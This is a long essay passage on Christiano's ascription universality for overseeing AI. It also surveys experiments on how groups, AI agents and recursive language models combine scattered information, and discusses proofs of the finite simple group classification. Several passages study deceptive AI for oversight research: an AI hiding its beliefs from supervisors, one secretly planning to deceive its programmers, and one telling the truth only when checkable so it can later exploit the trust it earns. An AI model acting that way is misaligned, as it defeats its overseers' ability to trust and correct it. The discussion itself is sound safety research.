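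The AI under supervision may hide what it believes, so asking it is not enough. Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer its beliefs from its moves, for instance that a certain line of play wins for Black. We can also assume that it is trying to look like a human player, and ascribe to it beliefs about what humans do. A third method looks at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, we might say it knows that the number is prime. Christiano is not sure that anyone can make this method precise, since it requires us to imagine that a truth of arithmetic is false.

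Roughly, it is reasonable to ascribe a belief to an agent if the ascription doesn't supply the hard reasoning behind that belief. Shah's example is an agent that always answers "Yes". It answers correctly when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to say that it believes the theorem.

The third step compares the two sets of beliefs. We cannot demand that the tree be more accurate than the AI about everything, because even learning something true makes some estimates worse. A forecaster who correctly learns that clouds are gathering will raise her estimate of the chance of rain, and it may stay dry. Christiano therefore judges the two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of an observer. Let X be any quantity, T(X) the tree's estimate of X, and Φ any piece of information about what the tree and the AI believe. Writing E for the observer's own expectations,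 the tree dominates the AI if, for every X and every suitable Φ:

E[X | Φ] = E[T(X) | Φ]

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her estimate of X equals the estimate she expects from the tree. Equivalently, E[X − T(X) | Φ] = 0, so learning about these beliefs never gives her reason to expect the tree's estimate to be too high or too low.

For example, suppose an AI has written software for a clinic. Let X be 1 if the software leaks patients' records and 0 otherwise, so an estimate of X is the probability of a leak. The tree's estimate is 2 per cent, but a study of the AI's workings suggests that the AI's estimate is 90 per cent. If the tree dominates the AI, an observer who learns both estimates will settle on 2 per cent. If she would instead choose 40 per cent, the tree does not dominate the AI, because she thinks the AI's estimate may reflect something that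 the tree's does not. The formula also applies when she knows less. Suppose she learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50 per cent, and thinks the tree's is equally likely to be 2 or 80 per cent. Her own estimate must then be the average of those two, 41 per cent.

To avoid paradoxes, Christiano restricts Φ, roughly, to information that could be confirmed by knowing a finite number of estimates approximately. He admits that quantities related to the beliefs themselves remain tricky. For example, if X is 1 when the tree puts the chance that X is 1 below one half, and 0 otherwise, any answer the tree gives will be wrong.

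Domination partly fills the role of justification in the traditional definition of knowledge. Shah imagines two simple programs, one that believes P = NP and one that believes P ≠ NP. One of them must be right, but neither belief is justified, so an observer has no reason to trust either program over a tree that is unsure. The program that is right is in the same position as William, who guessed correctly that his coin would land tails.

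Finally, Christiano requires the tree to dominate every sufficiently simple computation. No fixed tree could dominate every computation, since computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, so the tree must grow with the computation. Christiano hopes that one kind of tree with a budget of kn could dominate any tree of that kind with a budget of n, for some constant k. A system that can do this is ascription universal. In the idealised version, the tree's size depends only on the other computation's complexity, while in the practical version the tree can also use the computation as a hint, for example by examining the AI's training data or internal workings.

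### What the tree believes, and who trusts it

On this approach, because the answer given by the tree that ran the auction is a link to Mrs Patel's bid, the tree believes that her bid is the highest, although no individual copy believes this. The example is not evidence for the non-summative view of knowledge, because Christiano chose this way of ascribing beliefs for its usefulness and does not offer it as a general account of belief.

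It is also an odd sort of group belief, because the tree counts as believing whatever it would answer if asked, even on questions nobody has asked. Each question starts a new tree, with a new root and new leaves, so all these beliefs together belong to the procedure and not to any particular set of copies. Kallestrup would probably call most of them tendencies to form beliefs, since someone still has to work out the answers.

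Whether the tree dominates the AI depends just as much on what the observer knows about how each of them reached its beliefs. According to Christiano, two computations can produce exactly the same estimates, one by careful work and the other because someone wrote a lucky guess into it, and an observer may trust only the first. Domination requires the observer's trust, which could be mistaken. Some philosophical definitions of an epistemic authority, meaning someone whose word one has good reason to take, differ on this point. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) quotes one by Jäger, on which an authority must really be in a much better position to know, and the person relying on it must truly believe that it can help.

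Christiano would have preferred a definition on which the tree really is better informed, but he considers that unachievable. He thinks the weaker condition is enough for people who worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. If the tree dominates the AI from their standpoint, they no longer have reason to expect the AI to trick it. The AI may still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that the tree considers silly but that turns out to be true. If someone searches through many AIs, one of them may well be able to trick the tree, so Christiano requires that the tree also dominate the search.

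The observer must also trust the tree over herself, even about things that only she knows. When she has thought of the number seven, the formula holds only if she expects the tree's answer to be seven. For the same reason, Christiano says a debate judged by someone called Alice cannot be universal from his standpoint unless he believes Alice knows everything he does. One reader suggested a weaker condition, under which the observer, once she has learned the tree's estimate of X, need only ignore further information about the two sets of beliefs.

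Christiano replied with a counterexample, which we can fill in with numbers. The observer has tossed a coin and seen it land heads. X is the rent of a London flat if the coin landed heads, and of a Paris flat if it landed tails. The tree and the AI both know that the London rent is £1,000 and the Paris rent is £2,000, but not how the coin landed, so the tree's estimate of X is £1,500. The observer knows only how the coin landed. If she learns what the AI believes about the London rent, she will change her estimate to £1,000. So the tree fails the weaker condition although it knows everything the AI knows.

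### Reading beliefs off behaviour

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that Christiano's method amounts to deducing an agent's beliefs from its outputs. He had already shown that, in general, one cannot deduce an agent's preferences this way, even by favouring simple explanations. For example, someone who loses a chess game quickly may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Armstrong concluded that an interpreter who does not know how an agent is irrational has to make assumptions about its irrationality, and so prescribes the agent's beliefs instead of discovering them.

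Christiano did not answer Armstrong directly, but he later wrote in the same discussion that he was not assuming any "fact of the matter" about what a system believes. The tree has to dominate the beliefs that every reasonable method ascribes, so nobody has to decide which method is right. He would even let someone say that an adding program has beliefs about "what kinds of operations will please God", because an arbitrary belief gives the observer no reason to prefer the program's view to the tree's. A computation is hard to dominate because of the work it does that makes its beliefs accurate.

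This is a good reply, and later results suggest that Christiano was right not to rely on a single interpretation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe an AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for ordinary patients. It then has to treat new patients who are taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. On one model of the world that fits everything the AI has learned, the first treatment would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent. On another model that fits equally well, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The AI's past behaviour therefore does not reveal which treatment it now thinks is better. Bellot and colleagues also prove that nobody can infer from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful or fair it believes its decisions are.

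Behaviour can reveal more when the agent is very capable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates Richens and Everitt's theorem that if an agent does nearly as well as possible however its surroundings change, its choices determine an approximate model of the causes that matter to its goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a procedure that recovers such an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, with limited error. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that behaviour is not, in general, enough to identify every detail of the model. Christiano's approach does not require one correct model to recover, but it is still hard to say precisely which ascriptions are reasonable, and Christiano called this the least formal part of his definition.

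Evan Hubinger pointed out a gap here in *Nuances with ascription universality*, a post from February 2019. Suppose an AI is secretly planning to deceive its programmers, and someone replaces it with a table that gives the same outputs as the AI for every input. The table does no thinking, so its inner workings contain no deceptive beliefs, yet it will do the same harm. Hubinger's remedy is to also count the beliefs of whatever process produced the table. An AI's training can have a similar effect, so making the finished system transparent may not be enough if its training remains opaque. Hubinger used a definition on which a system is universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as the beliefs ascribed to it in any other way, and Christiano thought this definition was probably better in the long run.

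### Trusting a standpoint that knows less

Hugh can recognise faces that a tree of low-bandwidth copies of him may never identify, so the tree is not universal by Hugh's standards. Christiano considered judging such a tree from the standpoint of a more limited Hugh who cannot recognise those faces either, but he noted that this raises the question of whether the limited standpoint is good enough.

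Wei Dai, who questioned Christiano at length about these proposals, thought Christiano had given no reason to trust it. Dai did not see why you should expect an AI to be safe just because someone who knows less than you does. Christiano replied with the example of becoming convinced that, without knowing much chemistry, you would expect an AI to do good. He thinks you should be pretty happy with that. The AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist could have foreseen, but he thinks you should not expect a safety problem overall.

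The example is reassuring if chemistry has little to do with how the AI chooses its plans. If the AI knows a lot of chemistry, it might choose a plan because only a chemist would see what was wrong with it. Christiano could reply that someone ignorant of chemistry can still see that the AI's chemical predictions keep coming true. She would then trust the AI about chemistry, so from her standpoint the tree could dominate the AI only by learning the chemistry too. This reply doesn't cover expertise whose results she cannot check. Christiano regarded this dependence on a standpoint as a defect and expected to change the definition before anyone built a system that relied on it.

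### Ramanujan's intuition

To dominate an AI, the tree must use whatever the AI has learned, even if no copy would have thought of it. Christiano described how this might work when an AI makes good predictions by reasoning from axioms that its training has selected. The tree can follow the reasoning, see that the axioms predict the training data well, and infer that they are probably true. It can then use them to reach the AI's other conclusions.

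Identifying an AI's beliefs is harder when the AI represents the world in an unfamiliar way. Christiano imagines one that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. The simulation could be described as having beliefs about Alice and Bob, who are in the room, but nothing in it is labelled "Alice". The tree would have to search for rules that connect patterns of atoms with people, and keep the one that best explained what it already knew about Alice and Bob. Christiano was most worried about opaque methods that work even though there may be no argument for them that people can understand.

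Alex Zhu, who had organised a workshop on AI safety, asked whether HCH could match the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for solving problems by sudden insight. If HCH is universal, it should dominate an AI that finds theorems as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that people can check Ramanujan's results through explicit steps of reasoning, since mathematicians have verified most of them, but saw no reason to think that such steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results.

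Another reader thought the stories about Ramanujan were exaggerated. In the best-known one, his colleague G. H. Hardy mentions a taxi numbered 1729, and Ramanujan replies that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways. According to Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge, and none of his results just "came to" him. This makes him a worse example, but an AI might still have intuitions that nobody can explain.

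Christiano answered that a universal system may use an intuition "because it works". If an AI has proposed a thousand theorems and mathematicians have proved every one, the tree can reasonably infer that the next is probably true. Any copy who drew this inference would trust the conclusion on the evidence of the AI's record, without knowing why the theorem holds. The tree has to do more only if the same intuition also suggests facts that nobody can check against the record.

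Dai objected that the record fits about as well with the hypothesis that the AI's statements are true only when people can check them. Christiano thought this would probably be catastrophic only if the AI were trying to bring something about. For example, it might be making true statements to earn trust that it planned to exploit. To dominate that AI, the tree would have to know about the plan, and a list of proved theorems would not reveal it.

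The answer to Zhu's question depends on what the tree is for. A tree that supervises a Ramanujan-like AI can use its results without sharing its insight, but a tree that has to do the mathematics itself needs that insight. Hubinger argued more generally in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that if advanced work needs flashes of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce, an AI that imitates such trees will fall behind its competitors.

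Dai also worried about how much computation the tree would need. Christiano assumed that a tree could dominate any computation that was smaller by some constant factor, but to work out how an unfamiliar method succeeds, the tree might first have to develop a new theory. If understanding a computation of N steps took N² steps, a tree would need a trillion steps to understand a computation of a million. Christiano replied that the tree need only understand what facts the other system knows, not everything that it does. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, takes very little computation and probably "doesn't know anything you don't". This is plausible for linear regression, but for an AI that has found thousands of useful patterns, learning which facts it knows might be nearly as hard as understanding it completely. Christiano's reply doesn't show that a constant factor would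 be enough.

### Work since 2019

Few researchers have taken up ascription universality under that name. *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021) develops one of its uses, which Shah also describes. A tree can go wrong even if each copy behaves well, so before anyone relies on its answer, a second tree looks for the best argument that the work behind the answer was harmful and then judges that argument. The second tree does this three times and takes a majority vote. If a tree goes wrong once in a million times, and a checking tree, which needs ten times the budget, goes wrong ten times as often, the chance that at least two of the three checks go wrong is about three in ten billion. This assumes the checks fail independently, but an argument that fools one copy of Hugh would fool the others. Shah adds that the checking tree has to be universal with respect to the tree it checks, since otherwise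 it might not recognise the harm.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues develop a similar idea in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which studies programs that estimate a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments they have so far. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true total, 78. They argue that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In one version of this principle, the estimator's best guess about its later estimate should equal its present estimate.

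This resembles the formula for domination, in which the observer cannot predict the tree's errors, but it concerns a single estimator at different stages rather than whether one system knows what another does. Christiano and colleagues also consider a version without an observer, in which the estimator's errors must average zero over a known range of problems. That would avoid the dependence on a standpoint that Christiano disliked in 2019. But they prove that meeting such a condition exactly, with one simple type of estimator, can be as hard as a class of counting problems that have no known fast method.

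Other researchers have pursued guarantees for debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses tasks too complex for people to understand and check directly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research on such oversight generally assumes there is some way to certify a correct answer, and neglects how an AI learns to give correct answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept an AI's claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

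These methods are easier to make precise than universality because they test only whether a particular answer is correct, not what else the AI knows. That is enough for many questions, but it would not be enough for the overseer of the AI that writes novels, who might never think to ask whether the best chapters came from another book.

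## Experiments on whether groups combine scattered information, 1985 to 2026

The logic of distributed knowledge does not settle whether members will tell one another what they know, and HCH relies on copies who can divide up a question and combine the answers. Experiments can test how well real groups do either. Psychologists have studied how people pool facts since the 1980s, and researchers have since run similar tests on AI agents and on trees of workers who each see only part of a problem.

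### Hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, imagine three people who have to choose between A and B. There are seven equally good reasons to choose A and four to choose B, and the three people know the following:

| | Reasons for A | Reasons for B |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second person | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
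| Third person | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

Each person knows four reasons to choose B and three to choose A, so she should prefer B. Together they know seven reasons to choose A and four to choose B, so they would all prefer A if they told one another everything. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because no member can see from her own facts that A is better.

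In the experiment, groups of four students chose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each, according to ratings from a separate sample. In 18 groups, every member read full descriptions. In the other 38, each member read partial descriptions that together gave the group all the information. In one version, each member read two of A's eight good points and all four of his bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of his four bad ones.

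Of the groups with full descriptions, 83 per cent chose A. Only 18 per cent of the other groups did, although the instructions had warned everyone that fellow members might have information they lacked. In the version that favoured B, 61 per cent of members preferred him before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards. The seven groups that chose A without full descriptions all happened to include at least two members who already preferred him. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to bring out more facts, so in another version half of each group read descriptions that favoured B and half read ones that favoured C, but these groups were no more likely to choose A.

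One explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose each of the three people in the table has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any reason she knows. A reason that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and a reason that only one knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. On average, the discussion includes about 2.6 reasons for B and 2.5 for A, although there are far more reasons for A.

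This cannot be the whole explanation. A listener who counted only what was new to her would hear, on average, 1.2 new reasons for A and none for B. She would then have 4.2 reasons for A and 4 for B, so she should be undecided, not surer of B. Stasser and Titus also suggest that people remember and mention facts in favour of the candidate they already prefer, partly because others expect them to argue for him. After the discussion, members of the groups with partial descriptions recalled more of the winner's good points than before, though most had already read about these. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) adds that groups have limited time and make limited effort.

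Stasser and Titus called Candidate A "best" only because he had the most points that the separate sample had rated as good, and they say they do not mean that he was the correct choice. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three a question with a right answer, which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. These groups also talked more about what everyone already knew, but how well they decided depended only on how much they discussed the facts that a single member held.

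The result has held up well. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. According to Han's *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), it found that groups with hidden profiles discussed substantially more shared than unique information, and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Before discussion, a group with a hidden profile has distributed knowledge of all the facts that favour A. Most of the student groups still chose somebody else, so it is more natural to say that this distributed knowledge was not enough for them to know that A was the better candidate. The successful groups don't support the non-summative view either, because once a group has pooled its facts, its members know them too. The experiments measure whether facts held by one member become available to the rest, and both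 sides of the philosophical dispute can accept every result.

### The same test with AI agents

Han ran a version with language models in which sharing was compulsory. There are twelve possible answers and sixteen cards, each with one clue, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. Each worker copies its cards into a standard form. Software checks each copy against the card and enters the accurate ones in a common table, and a final model reads the table and answers. The results depended on how many cards the workers had:

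| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Table settles the answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers, two cards each | 36% | 0% of trials | 26% |
| Three workers, four cards each | 76% | 94% of trials | 96% |
| Four workers, four different cards each | 100% | 100% of trials | 100% |

In the first row, three workers with two cards each have at most six of the sixteen cards, so even together they usually lack the answer. This row therefore does not show a failure to share. The table shows that the final model was right about as often as possible given the clues it received.

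Han also compared the full system, which used a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with a 70-billion-parameter model that had the same cards and number of calls but no common table. The smaller model did better by 58 percentage points. Han concludes that "distributed possession is not yet collective availability", and that a stronger reasoner cannot use clues that never reach it. But in three other tasks, where a model could in principle work everything out from the raw records, Han found that such rules gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 no advantage.

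Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what to say. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave hidden profiles to groups of agents. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing that the others do not:

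- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, the groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. They were right 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion and 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 and 73.3 per cent on the same tasks. People were therefore less accurate than the model when they had complete information, but their accuracy fell less when the information was scattered.

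Li and colleagues then looked for where the agents failed. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right only 3.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Telling the agents to share everything raised accuracy only to 46.7 per cent on the original three tasks. Requiring each agent to state one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong raised accuracy to 80 per cent on the 18 tasks.

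Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven. This result counts against enlarging a group to gather more information.

GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it usually got right with all the facts and wrong with only one agent's share. This selects for tasks in which the agents need to talk, not for tasks in which talking fails, so it is not a strong reason to think the tasks were unfair. A better reason for caution is that the models date from 2025 or earlier and their scores varied widely. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent.

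The problem persisted in October 2026, when Park, Jeong and colleagues, in *TeamGym*, tested eight models on decisions based on contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each decision, they identified a set of facts that together settled it, all of which were needed. Giving each agent one of these facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, compared with giving them all to a single model. Giving the agents the source documents instead, and leaving them to find the facts, lowered it by another 19.9 points.

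The second drop bears on Bird's claim that a community knows what its members could look up. An agent with a contract in front of it is, in Lackey's phrase, in a position to know what it says, but the teams often still failed to use the crucial clause. Bird could reply that these teams lacked the settled habits of a scientific field, and Park and colleagues did find that training teams only on the quality of their final decisions improved how they worked together.

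### Passing on conclusions instead of facts

Members can also fail to combine what they know because they share their estimates instead of the facts behind them. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents who have to decide whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent will correctly estimate a 50 per cent chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. The agents can settle the question by telling each other the types, but they learn nothing by exchanging these estimates.

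In a harder version, which also involved capacity and temperature, Chu and Shen found that the best way of combining the agents' probabilities was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the facts was right in all 60. Probabilities were enough in another task, where three agents each read a sensor that was right 70 per cent of the time. Each reading was evidence about the machine by itself, whereas a connector type is uninformative until someone compares it with the other. The facts about Jimmy in Chicago were like the connector types. The officer who knew which T-shirt Jimmy had on would have had no useful opinion about where he was, so the department would have lost the clue if it had collected only opinions.

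Having all the information does not guarantee that a model will use it correctly. When Chu and Shen sent a model an entire table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right.

### Ought's experiments with people

The agents in these tests could talk to the whole group, whereas a copy in HCH sees only his question and the answers to any questions he asks. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tested similar restrictions on people.

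Ought (2018) described an early experiment called Relay, in which people took turns on a mathematical programming puzzle. Each had ten minutes and could leave notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up and spent a total of about 47 hours on 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, solving four of the puzzles. One person would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a typical puzzle, but the comparison is rough because many puzzles received only a few attempts. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a mistake in a single line of code was never fixed because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find it.

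In the other experiment, seven to ten people at a time answered reading questions from an American university entrance exam by splitting them into a tree of smaller questions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours. Sessions lasted only an hour, so the participants finished few questions. Ought thought that with practice and more time they could learn to answer such questions reliably, and judged that splitting up problems was neither surprisingly easy nor hard.

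Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the organisation then changed its approach. Splitting up any interesting task took enormous trees of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so Ought began to split up the checking. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review that only the experts could read in full. Both experts answered each question the judge asked, and another judge then had to choose between their answers in the same way. These trees also grew too large. One had 42 subquestions and took 195 assignments by 22 people over more than two months without producing an answer.

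Ought (2020) then fixed the size of the trees in advance. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The tree counted as true only if every step seemed sound. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, about half of them for false claims.

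Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Trees with two levels of support classified 69 per cent of claims correctly, but Ought chose the best-performing way of combining the judgments after seeing the results. With other settings, accuracy fell as low as 55 per cent. Different judges gave very different answers about the same step, so the method was unreliable.

Some errors had the same cause as the failures in hidden profiles. One false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it clear that they were adults (one had finished college, for example), but these hints were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. A judge who saw only the quotations could not have noticed the hints, however carefully she reasoned, and more judges would not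 have helped unless someone had known which passages to show them.

### Models that call themselves

Language models have done better at this kind of divided work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested a system for answering questions about very long texts. The text is stored in a programming environment, and a main model, called the root, initially receives only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for access. The root writes code that searches the text, splits it up and sends pieces to other calls of a language model. Their answers are stored as data, which the root can combine with more code. In the main tests, the root was GPT-5 and the helpers were a smaller model, GPT-5-mini.

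Four of the tests show what the helpers added. One asked about large collections of computer code, and one asked questions whose answers lay in several of 1,000 documents. In a test called OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and add up the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to compare nearly every pair of entries. Scores are out of 100:

| | Computer code | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
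|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Programming environment, no helpers | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| One level of helpers | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Up to three levels of helpers | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

GPT-5 alone scored 0 on the documents because they were too long for it to take in. Most of the improvement on the first two tests came from letting one model search the text with code, so it is weak evidence about groups. The helpers mattered when the answer depended on almost every line. On OOLONG, one level of helpers raised the score from 36 to 56. This cost an average of 43 cents a question, compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone.

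Adding more levels of helpers sometimes made results worse. With a different model, Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues found that letting helpers call their own helpers cut the OOLONG score from 48 to 26. They blame the model's frequent coding mistakes, which spread to the calls below. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, found that deeper trees produced redundant calls, badly formatted answers and long delays.

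How the root divides the work also matters. On a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent of the problems, and the recursive system solved 50.6 per cent. But on the mathematics problems the recursive system solved only 5.6 per cent, against 26 per cent for the model alone. With hints on how to split up the problems, it solved 32 per cent of the mathematics and 65.6 per cent overall. Christiano's hopes for HCH depend on the root finding good ways to divide problems it cannot solve, and here the root often needed help.

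*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter design, very similar to a leaf in Hugh's tree, in which each call receives only its own subproblem and returns only its answer. This design is safe as long as the caller asks for what it needs. A caller that asked two helpers how likely the connectors were to match would get two useless answers.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, the root can also return an answer it has not read. It can store the final result as data and return it without displaying it, which allows answers longer than any one call could write. OOLONG-Pairs asks for long lists, which the system builds by joining the results of many calls. The person who asked may then be the first to read the whole list, like Zarubin with the sentence from the stadium. The root is in the same position as the copy who passed on the link to Mrs Patel's bid, except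 that it is also unclear whether a language model knows anything. A benchmark score does not depend on who has read the list, so it cannot be used to settle whether the system knew what was in it. The score matters more to the reader, because even the best one, 76, means that many entries were wrong or missing.

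## Proofs that no one person has followed, 1983 to 2026

Since the 1980s, mathematicians have relied on a theorem whose proof is too long for anyone to have read in full. It concerns groups in the mathematical sense, which are collections of symmetries. For example, a cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same, and doing any two in turn has the same effect as one of the 24. Some finite groups break down into smaller ones, much as 12 breaks down into 2 × 2 × 3. Mathematicians call the rest simple. The theorem, called the classification of finite simple groups, lists them as eighteen infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. The hard part was proving that the list is complete.

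About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in some 500 articles, which run to between 10,000 and 15,000 pages. Nobody was in charge, though Daniel Gorenstein came closest, with a sixteen-step plan that he proposed in 1971. He later announced that they had finished in February 1981, but they had only a faulty sketch of a proof for one large class, the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with a book of about 1,000 pages.

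The philosophers Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, ask who knew the theorem, and when. They draw on Steingart's history *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012), which describes how much the proof's authors had to trust one another. Gorenstein admitted in a published review of a paper by John Walter that he had not read the argument in complete detail. Asked about this in a 1981 interview, he said, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

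### Who knew the classification

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish three meanings of "knowing a theorem". A person may know that the theorem is true, perhaps because someone told her. She may know the proof, meaning that she understands how it goes and could carry it out. Or she may know that the theorem is true because she has worked through the proof herself.

No one person knows the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Gorenstein and perhaps a dozen others had a good overview of its stages, but none of them could use all the techniques. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that group theorists knew the proof between them once it was complete in 2004. Each author understood her own part and could teach it, and a few people knew how the parts fitted together. NASA knows how to make a space shuttle in the same way, because its programmers know how to design the software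 and its chemists know how to make the fuel. Habgood-Coote calls this fragmented knowledge in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*.

The classification of finite simple groups is a much better case of collective knowledge than a class in which each pupil has read a different chapter, because the mathematicians could consult one another and some of them saw how everything connected. But it gives little support to the non-summative view, on which a group can know something that none of its members knows. Three sisters can own six houses between them without there being a fourth owner, and mathematicians can likewise hold a proof between them without the group being a further knower. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell themselves deny that group theorists form an agent with aims of its own. The idea that knowledge can be divided among people also suits skills better than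 facts. Knowing how to make the fuel is part of knowing how to make a shuttle, but someone who has proved one lemma does not know part of the fact that the list of finite simple groups is complete.

Individuals could still know that the list is complete by relying on the others. In 1980 they could not, because the proof was missing 1,000 pages. Gorenstein also argued that so many people had studied simple groups from so many angles that they could not have overlooked one. Most of us know that our country is not at war by the same reasoning, since we would have heard. But Gorenstein's argument works only if people would have found a missing group. According to a story that Steingart quotes, a colleague asked John Thompson, one of the main contributors, to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a group that the classification had missed. Thompson said he had "no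 chance". If he could not have found a missing group even knowing that one existed, the lack of reports was weak evidence that there were none.

Serious errors could also go unnoticed. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a version of the whole proof that a computer had checked step by step. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) explains that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote this version in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 notable problems in the published work. The worst, described in Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), was that the 1986 proof of one key component depended on a false assertion. The component and the classification are both true, but Axiom needed a new proof of the component.

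So the pieces that group theorists held in 2004 did not form a proof. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell allow a proof to contain errors if the community could easily fix them without substantial new mathematics. Perhaps the group theorists could have fixed this one if they had noticed it. If not, they did not know the theorem by proof. People who believed it on their word were then like Hyde, Miller's newspaper reader, who was right about Einstein although the scientists behind the headline lacked the evidence they claimed to have.

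### Five hundred parts, each almost certain

A proof that depends on 500 articles is even more exposed to error than an answer that depends on twenty reports. Suppose the articles are all equally likely to be free of serious error, and that errors in different articles are independent. The chance that all 500 are sound is then the chance for one article multiplied by itself 500 times:

| Chance that each article is sound | Chance that all 500 are sound |
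|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 95% |

In the middle row, an author could reasonably claim to know that her own article is right, but nobody could claim to know that the whole proof is, even after all the authors had met and told one another everything. So people can each know part of a proof without anyone being entitled to trust the whole.

The theorem is more likely to be true than its proof is to be sound, because a flawed proof can have a true conclusion, as this one did. A second proof would also increase confidence in the theorem. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a shorter, more orderly one, and eight of an expected eleven volumes had appeared by 2018. If two independent proofs each had a 61 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 85 per cent. But these two proofs share many ideas, so the real gain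 is probably smaller.

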